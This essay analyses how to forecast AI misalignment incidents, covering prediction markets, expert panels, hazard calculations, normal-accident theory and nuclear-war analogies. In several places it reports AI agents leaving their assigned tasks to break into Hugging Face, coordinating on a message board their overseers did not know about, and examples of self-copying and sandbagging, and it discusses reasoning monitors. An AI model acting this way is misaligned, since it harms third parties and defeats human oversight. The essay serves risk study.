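Averaging over several classes is better than picking one, but the result still depends on which classes are on the list. Adding a second class with the shuttle's rate would raise the average from 4% to over 6%, even though another kind of rocket would provide little new information about AI. If a forecaster chose every class because of a famous accident, the average will have the same bias.

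### The case against any reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never one correct reference class. In their view, a rate taken from past events becomes less reliable the less the process behind the new event resembles the processes behind the old ones. Rates are most reliable for coin tosses. For car accidents, they suggest, an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen. Rates for political events are less reliable still. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, suggests that a Greek exit from the euro could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

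They place human extinction caused by AI far beyond all of these. The main uncertainties are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they think past extinctions and industrial accidents provide no information about either. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries using species extinctions as a comparison. One commenter notes that some extinct human species disappeared partly by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*, and would not count those as relevant extinctions, so people can disagree about which cases belong even in a class that seems concrete.

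Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, much as Gelman and colleagues used near-tied elections to estimate the chance of an exact tie. No comparable physical relationship connects small AI failures to extinction.

They argue that a forecaster's track record can't fill the gap either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows these probabilities too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second might exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably from their scores that the first was better.

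Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help an insurer, who has to assume some probability in order to set a premium.

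*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, raises a different objection, that even two forecasters with unlimited computing power and perfect logic could disagree indefinitely. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence changes the odds between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose one person thinks AI will cause a catastrophe by default and another thinks institutions will keep it safe. If both expected the past few years to look as they did, those years give neither a reason to change their mind. Some news may even widen their disagreement. If a model finds many security holes, one could see it as a dangerous weapon and the other as a useful defensive tool.

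The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not resolve such a dispute. If the pessimist expects a 5% chance of catastrophe a year and the optimist 0.1%, then 50 years without a catastrophe favour the optimist by about 12 to 1. The argument works only if the pessimist expects no catastrophe until AI reaches some capability it does not yet have. Many people who worry about extinction hold that view, and for them the years without a catastrophe so far provide almost no evidence.

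One commenter imagines intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized meteor approaching their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. The aliens could calculate their chances from physics without any earlier case, and the commenter thinks everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics can inform estimates of AI risk in the same way. The essay's author replies that the aliens agree on how meteors move, whereas people disagree about whether and how AI would cause a catastrophe. The author seems right about extinction. But the commenter is right that the lack of an earlier case isn't the real obstacle, and experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour can settle parts of the dispute about mechanisms.

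### Does the objection apply to smaller incidents?

The objection is much weaker for break-ins by AI agents. These have happened several times, so a forecaster can use the record of past break-ins instead of one from another technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that AI milestones can be forecast, because such events are neither unique nor rare. The number of break-ins next year is a similar sort of quantity.

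Another commenter on their essay argues that a risk estimate for policy, at any severity, needs a baseline showing what would happen without precautions. AI has no natural baseline because companies make their products controllable as part of ordinary development. For break-ins, testers can create one by running the same model with and without its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it found a difference of more than a hundredfold, but nobody can run that comparison for extinction.

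For a misalignment incident that causes a billion-dollar loss, the closest comparison may be large failures of ordinary software. The NotPetya malware attack in 2017 and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 each caused losses that analysts estimated in the billions of dollars, so such events have occurred at least twice in ten years. In both cases the damage spread because many organisations ran the same software, and a fault shared by every copy of an AI model would spread the same way. However, we can't use these events to estimate what share of future losses misaligned AI will cause.

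The LessWrong essay proposes that people with rival views agree in advance on precursors and what each would imply. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. Forecasters estimating the chance of a billion-dollar loss could agree now that a break-in lasting a month despite efforts to stop it would raise their estimates, and that a year in which agent use doubled without any break-in extending beyond a single company would lower them. They could then learn from the same events even if they disagreed about the starting probability.

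## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they done?

At the end of 2024 the investor Rob Toews predicted that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025, though he didn't expect it to hurt anyone. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* reproduces his examples: a model that secretly copies itself to another server and a model that deliberately does badly on tests to avoid stricter scrutiny. Manifold's traders gave the prediction a 48% chance in April 2025 and a 40% chance by October.

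In December, Toews marked the prediction wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025). He considered one candidate, a hacking campaign in which a group backed by the Chinese state got Claude to attack its targets, but rejected it because the hackers had chosen the goals. He wrote that no true AI safety incident had happened, "or at least was publicly reported". He added that one "will happen eventually", but nobody can mark that prediction wrong because it has no deadline.

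### A month late, or six, or years early

The earliest known break-in by a misaligned model took place in January 2026, so Toews's prediction for 2025 missed by about a month at most. That is very close for an estimate of a date, but the prediction counts as wrong under yes-or-no scoring, just as it would if nothing had happened until 2040.

Toews's mark for his own prediction also depended on what companies had disclosed. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August. If the model had broken in a few weeks earlier, in December 2025, Toews would still have marked himself wrong. Manifold would also have settled the bets the same way, because the market's rules made his verdict final.

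Whether the January case counts depends on the definition. Toews wanted a system "formulating and acting on its own goals" against its users' intentions. Anthropic's models were only pursuing their assigned tasks, so he might reject all of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents fit better, since many of them knowingly went outside their assigned tasks to attack Hugging Face. If that was the first incident, his prediction was more than six months early. One Manifold trader pointed out that a looser definition would include a Tesla that had already driven itself into a truck.

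The traders knew about this problem. One wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and someone other than Toews applied them. But a user criticized strict criteria under Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a set of questions inspired by the prediction, complaining that no event would ever "directly and unambiguously" qualify.

The price suggests traders were betting on more than the hazard. With a steady hazard, a 48% chance in April should have fallen to roughly 20% by October, because most of the year had passed without an incident. A price of 40% so late in the year makes sense if traders thought the hazard had more than doubled, or if they expected Toews to grade his own prediction generously. With only 18 traders and no real money at stake, it is hard to tell which.

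The Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The April price scores 0.23, the October price scores 0.16, and Toews, if his "will" meant 100%, gets the worst possible score of 1. If he had counted an incident in December, he would have scored a perfect 0 and the October price would have scored 0.36. Because a few weeks can reverse the ranking, one result cannot show who is the better forecaster.

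### The expert panel of May and June 2026

The most useful recent forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming the event does happen, the experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

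Multiplying these answers gives a rough timetable. For the experts, a quarter of 62% is 15.5% by 2031, half is 31% by 2035, and the full 62% applies to 2050. Inverting the earlier formula gives the cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − P), which is 0.168 by 2031 and 0.371 by 2035. The difference is 0.203 over four years, or about 5% a year. The table counts from the middle of 2026 and treats each date as the end of that year.

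| Period | Experts: chance by end of period | Experts: hazard per year | Superforecasters: chance by end of period | Superforecasters: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% | 35% | 6.0% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% | 70% | 5.2% |

The experts' forecasts therefore imply a roughly flat hazard of 3 to 5% a year for a quarter of a century. People will probably use AI much more by then, so a flat hazard implies that the per-use rate will fall. If use doubles every year, the per-use rate has to fall about 45-fold by the end of 2031. With the same growth in use but a constant per-use rate, a hazard that starts at 3% a year would give an 85% chance of an incident by the end of 2031, instead of 15.5%. Even if use grows by only 20% a year, the per-use rate has to fall almost 90-fold by 2050 to keep the hazard flat.

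Safer systems need not explain all of this fall, because the hazard for 2040 assumes 14 years without an incident, which would themselves lower the estimated rate. Few panellists probably thought about per-use rates, since they were giving probabilities and dates, and people may tend to spread risk evenly over time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the same experts' forecasts for a far worse event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which is again a nearly flat hazard, between 0.06% and 0.09% a year.

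The multiplication is only approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, three panellists might give the event a 90%, 62% and 20% chance, and put 10%, 25% and 60% of that chance before the end of 2031. The medians multiply to 15.5%, but the panellists' individual chances for that period are 9%, 15.5% and 12%, which have a median of 12%. The panel's true median could be higher or lower than the table shows.

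A more serious limit is that the question covers all harm driven by AI. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Many such events would result from mistakes or misuse rather than misalignment. If, for illustration, misalignment accounted for a fifth of the hazard, the experts' forecast would imply a 3% chance of a misalignment incident of this size by the end of 2031 and 18% by 2050.

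### How much of the disagreement is about the threshold?

Other forecasts look far more alarming. In October 2025, users of Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction before 2032 that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and a 40% chance to one that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The page for dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) listed both questions.

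Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has nearly the same threshold as the easier Metaculus question, because it counts each death as $10 million in losses. In October 2025, its traders gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 45% by 2027 and 71% by 2030.

| Event | Forecast | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, AI malfunction | Metaculus: 80% before 2032 | 26% |
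| $1 billion, with deaths at $10 million each | Manifold: 71% by 2030 | 24% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, AI malfunction | Metaculus: 40% before 2032 | 8% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, any AI-driven event | Panel experts: 15.5% by 2031 | 3% |
| A tenth of humanity killed, AI-caused | Panel experts: 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% |

The two sites' forecasts agree closely when the threshold is the same. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $200 billion, and from 100 deaths to 1,000, cuts the Metaculus hazard to about a third.

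But the threshold can't explain the whole gap between Metaculus and the panel. Any event that meets the threshold in Metaculus's harder question, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in costs, also meets the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, and the panel's question isn't limited to malfunctions. The panel should therefore have given a higher probability than the 40% Metaculus users gave to their harder question, but its experts gave 15.5%. The hazard differs roughly eightfold between the first row and the experts. The threshold accounts for a factor of three at most, and the remaining factor of nearly three reflects disagreement about AI or about what would count as an AI-driven event.

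Even experienced forecasters who work together can disagree widely. When Samotsvety (2024), a group known for its forecasting record, estimated the chance of an AI disaster, its six members gave answers from 1% to 40%, which the group combined into 9.7%. One member said their own estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%.

The word "catastrophic" adds to the confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those figures seem to contradict the panel's 0.3% unless the reader checks the definitions.

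### What calibration can mean for a one-off event

A 62% forecast for 2050 can be checked only once, perhaps 24 years from now. Forecasters can get feedback sooner by splitting the question into shorter deadlines. The experts' forecast implies a chance of about 3% for the coming year, and asking a new question each year would give 24 results by 2050 if the event hasn't happened. Yearly results help distinguish between forecasters fairly quickly when they disagree a lot. For example, five years without a billion-dollar incident would favour a forecaster who puts the hazard at 3% a year over one who puts it at 24% by almost three to one.

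Judging forecasters' accuracy takes much longer when the events are very unlikely. Metaculus users gave about a 1% chance to a billion-dollar AI cyberattack on infrastructure before 2025, and 0.4% to the event in Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which had the same deadline. Neither happened. Both forecasts earned excellent scores, but if the events had been independent and each had a 10% chance, there would still have been an 81% chance that neither happened. By the rule of three, about 60 unrelated questions like these would all have to resolve "no" before a true rate of 5% became implausible.

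Forecasts with lower damage thresholds can be scored against more events. A forecaster could state the chance of AI incidents costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million next year as well as $1 billion, and results at the lower thresholds would soon show whether the estimates run high or low. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that such an incident would cause more than $100 million of damage during 2026. None of the incidents known by early December had cost close to that much, so the market will probably resolve "no".

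We can also score forecasters on a set of related questions. If someone gives each of 20 incidents a 10% chance and six happen, bad luck is a poor explanation, because six or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were right. That calculation assumes the incidents are independent, but the answers to 20 questions about break-ins at different companies could all depend on one contractor's mistake, as five of the 2026 break-ins may have.

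All of these methods need definitions that make clear whether a real event counts. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

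### The record on AI questions so far

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

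Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast did better, but still showed no advantage over continuing the trend. The no-change formula did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Scores for incident forecasts can mislead for the same reason, since a forecast of "no incident" will beat most careful estimates every year until an incident happens.

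Forecasts of AI ability have stayed too low since then. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the forecasts graded included Todd's own, but the two clear misses on that list were also too slow. The panel was similarly surprised in the spring. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that asked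 experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

Forecasters who expect too little AI progress will probably also expect too little harm, since the panel's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. But people who underestimate AI's abilities don't always underestimate its effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Toews, who expected an incident sooner than his market did, predicted it too early.

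There is also no obvious way to tell which forecasters to trust more on the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, and the most accurate quarter included both optimists and pessimists.

### Did forecasts move after July 2026?

The estimates had already been rising. Metaculus users put the chance of a malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage at 25% in October 2024 and 40% a year later, even though there was one less year for it to happen. The panel's survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so its 62% estimate can't reflect it.

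Some prominent people have since spoken in stronger terms. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the attack as evidence that the ingredients of a loss of control already exist, but declined to predict a severe one (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Neither statement includes a probability, so nobody will be able to score them.

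The numerical forecasts made since July come from AI models. On 10 September the Forecasting Research Institute had four leading models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Their median was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with the experts' 0.3% and 2% before the attack. The higher 2050 figure doesn't show that the risk tripled, because the forecasters changed along with the date. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with the lowest below the experts' 2%.

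It is unclear how far to trust AI forecasters. In July the best of them matched superforecasters on a standard test, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, and thinks the open problem is how quickly that skill declines on unusual ones. That problem applies to forecasts of a first catastrophe, which are very unusual questions.

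The institute plans to keep asking models the same questions, including some about misalignment incidents at several levels of severity, with deadlines as short as six months. This should show how much the next incident changes the forecasts, provided somebody also puts the questions to the old models. Otherwise, a jump in the forecasts could come from a new model rather than the incident, because the institute always uses the four highest-scoring models it can.

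## Does any of this show that an incident is inevitable?

The panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven disaster of the stated size would happen by the end of 2050, which leaves a 30% chance that none would. People often call a serious AI incident inevitable or only a matter of time, but they mean such different things by this that evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

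### What people mean by "inevitable"

Some people who call an incident inevitable mean that it will happen if we wait long enough, without saying by when. Toews, for example, writes that "It will happen eventually". Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reported in March 2026 that heads of AI companies fear such a disaster is "only a matter of time".

A prediction with a deadline can be proven wrong, and people who set one tend to give much lower probabilities than people who don't. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome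 within five years. If those 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all depended on the same conditions, it could be as low as 10%. Most of the 24 risks also have little to do with misalignment.

Others think certain kinds of system are bound to have accidents. *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the usual source for this view. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI and summarises it as the claim that any complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another "will inevitably experience a system accident".

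Some people call a disaster inevitable to persuade others to prevent it. The Independent quotes a 2021 blog post by the technology researcher Mario Herger, who called an "AI Pearl Harbor" inevitable because "we do not take it seriously until it happens". If enough people took the warning seriously, the prediction would fail, which is presumably what Herger wants. Krueger, whose nonprofit is called Evitable, also writes as if disaster were approaching, but he wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development and thinks it is possible.

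### A test for "certain in the long run"

The chance that an event ever happens depends on H, the cumulative hazard, over all future time:

P(ever) = 1 − exp(−H over all future time)

The chance that the event ever happens equals 1 only if the total hazard, H, grows without limit. A hazard can stay above zero forever and still have a finite total if it shrinks fast enough. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and halves every year, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the chance is about 18%.

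| Hazard per year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% at first, halving every year (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, 5%, 3.3%, …) | 25% | 40% | 47% | 100% |

Of the three hazards, the steady one makes the event least likely over the next ten years, although it makes the event certain eventually. An insurer writing ten-year policies should charge more under the halving hazard than under the steady one, even though the event will probably never happen under the halving hazard.

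The last two rows are identical for two years and differ by less than a percentage point in the third. Nobody could tell from a record of the first three years which row was right, yet the chance of an incident eventually approaches 100% in the last row and only 18% in the row above it. That certainty is also of little practical use, because the chance takes about 575 years to reach 50% and nearly six trillion years to reach 95%.

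### Which methods imply certainty?

When no incidents have occurred, an upper bound on their rate can't support the claim that one is inevitable, however high the bound is, because the range below it always includes zero.

A gamma prior implies that an incident is certain if exposure grows without limit, whatever the prior's shape a. After four years without a billion-dollar loss, and assuming equal risk every year, the chance of a first one in the next century is 96% for a = 1 but only 28% for a = 0.1. A forecaster can avoid the implied certainty by also giving some weight to a rate of exactly zero. If that weight is 20%, the forecast can never exceed 80%, and each further year without a loss lowers that maximum.

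When the hazard depends on use, whether an incident is eventually certain depends on how fast use grows and how fast the per-use rate falls. In the earlier example, where use doubled and the per-use rate fell fourfold every year, the chance of a billion-dollar loss ever happening was about 6%. If use doubled forever, the per-use rate would have to keep falling by more than half each year to keep an incident from becoming certain. But use can't double forever, because chips and electricity are limited. Once use levels off, any steady percentage fall in the per-use rate is enough. For example, a hazard of 2% a year that falls by 10% every year adds up to 0.2, which again gives an 18% chance of the event ever happening.

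Learning from failures as Duane's engineers did would not be enough to prevent an incident if total use kept growing. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures would grow without limit for any β above zero, though the growth can be slow. With β = 0.5, total use has to quadruple for the expected number of failures to double.

Extrapolating from tests can also involve assuming that an incident is inevitable. Jones and colleagues extrapolate along a straight line, which implies that the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory allows three shapes, one of which has a ceiling that could keep the chance far below 100%. Their experiments can't show which shape holds as the number of queries grows without limit.

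It is circular to argue that an incident is inevitable from a reference class made up only of known accidents, since every member has already had its accident. Estimating from a chain of precursors avoids this problem but requires a figure for every step. For example, if the share of break-ins that grow into billion-dollar losses falls fast enough, break-ins could continue forever without causing such a loss.

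### Are accidents normal?

Perrow wrote partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. His argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone has time to stop it. When a system has both properties, two or three small faults can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw, and extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

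Perrow thought better management couldn't easily solve this, because the two properties call for incompatible kinds of organisation. Complexity requires a decentralised one, where people on the spot are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone responds at once in the planned way.

A failure is "normal" here in the sense that the system was always capable of it, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains. The word doesn't mean that such failures are frequent. If the designers had foreseen the failure, they would probably have changed the design.

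AI systems seem to fit the description. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Maas argued in 2018 that they are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have goals besides safety and are racing one another. The attack on Hugging Face had some of these features. Nobody had planned for the agents to interact through a message board, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the resulting outage in July didn't know the board existed.

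Perrow's argument is a good reason to think that the hazard of a complex system stays above zero. But an incident is certain only if the hazard, added up over time, grows without limit, and his argument doesn't show that it does. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* claims that any system will produce normal accidents "at a large enough scale", but this doesn't follow either, because the accident rate may fall as the scale grows, which could keep the total hazard finite.

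Perrow did not regard every famous disaster as a normal accident either. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the 1999 edition of his book concludes that the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl all involved serious managerial failures and were not inevitable. The theory also suggests remedies, since Maas's list implies that developers could lower the risk by making AI easier to interpret, limiting its autonomy and speed, and keeping it out of some critical functions.

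### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations treated small errors as warnings and distrusted simple explanations. The carrier crews also offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because they were centralised and decentralised at different times. They followed a strict hierarchy in routine periods, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

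*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies this research to AI. Every AI system works inside a human organisation, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together be a high-reliability organisation. On this view, a reliable model isn't enough if the people around it ignore its near misses.

The reply refutes the claim that nothing can be done, but it can't prove that a disaster will never happen, because a long record with few accidents is still compatible with a rate above zero. The carriers' success may also be hard for AI companies to copy, because carrier crews have had decades to practise much the same operations, while AI companies change their models every few months.

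In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI companies are anywhere near this standard. Normalisation of deviance happens when people break a safety norm, nothing bad follows, and the breach gradually comes to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the *Challenger* disaster, where each flight that survived with eroded seals made the next easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think four conditions encourage this process and find all of them in AI companies. The companies are under pressure to release products, take past success as proof of safety, have internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and largely check their own work.

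This account plausibly explains why the hazard might not fall, but it is weak evidence that a disaster is certain, for reasons Barkett and colleagues partly accept. They chose their three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 Max crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, including aviation and nuclear power. Since airlines and nuclear plants rarely have disasters, these dynamics can't be enough to produce one.

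They call the present the "pre-disaster period" of AI development, a term that implies a disaster will follow, but they add that people can still interrupt the process. They also say it is logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That claim is too strong, because a record without incidents is evidence against high incident rates.

### The same argument about nuclear war

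The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was "a mathematical certainty". The political scientist Joseph Nye recalls this failed prediction in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022) and notes that the campaigner Helen Caldicott used the same phrase in the 1980s.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, set out the reasoning behind such claims in the late 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he imagines a person playing Russian roulette once a day. With a 600-chambered revolver, the chance of dying in the first month is only about 5%, but a player who never stops is still certain to die. Adding chambers would only delay this. Hellman thought that every crisis, small war and false alarm was another pull of the trigger, and that over a century these risks made nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

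The argument is valid if the hazard never falls towards zero. But the claim about a century also depends on the annual rate being high enough. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, later put the risk at roughly 0.3% to 3% a year, which gives a 26% to 95% chance over a century. Only the top of that range is high enough to call "virtually inevitable". Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* gives around 0.38% a year for a war between those two countries, or 32% over a century.

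Even experts can get the arithmetic wrong. Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years* quotes the physicist David Gross, who estimates the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and says a person's chances of living another 50 years are "very small". At that rate, the chance of going 50 years without a nuclear war is 36%. Gross may have treated the average wait of 50 years as a deadline.

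Nye's main objection is that the years aren't independent. Nye argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. People can also lower the risk deliberately. Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each later year's risk is 80% of the previous year's, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, so the chance that nuclear war ever happens is about 5%.

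Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the risk of war falls by the same percentage every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the probability goes to 1. For example, suppose the risk starts at 1% a year, and people cut it by 20% in the first year and by half as much each year after that. The risk levels off at about 0.65% a year, so war is still certain in the long run.

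Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. Hellman used a constant hazard because nobody can tell when the next such month will come, which makes a constant average a reasonable model for the near future. It is much less reasonable for the distant future. In a 2021 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman granted that major events would change the risk over very long periods and estimated it only for the next year. The chapter also rejects "the probability of a nuclear war" as meaningless unless it comes with a period of time.

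AI companies have responded to the 2026 break-ins somewhat as governments responded to the Cuban crisis. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures should lower the hazard. But a single improvement only delays an incident, as Hellman said about halving the number of warheads. The hazard has to keep falling to prevent an incident from eventually becoming certain, although a single large cut can matter more to people alive now. Cutting a steady hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year lowers the chance of an incident over a century from 63% to under 10%.

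It may be harder to keep reducing the hazard from AI than from nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of the models behind the July attack. If each developer halved its hazard every year but the number of developers with such models doubled every year, the total hazard would not fall.

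### Did the 2026 incidents prove the pessimists right?

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like the one in July and still don't know how to prevent it. Toner calls this an "open secret" in the industry. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander similarly complains that some people dismiss an event as speculative when it is "obviously about to happen" and accept it only after it happens.

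The break-in doesn't show that an incident was inevitable, just as rain doesn't show that the forecast should have been 100%. It does show that people who expected a break-in were right and that those who called the idea science fiction were wrong. But if one forecaster had been certain of a break-in by July 2026 and another had given it a 50% chance, the break-in would favour the first by only two to one. A prediction without a deadline deserves even less credit, because it couldn't have been proved wrong.

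The July attack also looks preventable, which in Perrow's terms makes it closer to a managerial failure than to a normal accident. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate the warning, because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring with the attack in mind. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Removing them, or rewarding agents for giving up, would have been simpler than monitoring and might have taken away much of the agents' motive for the attack.

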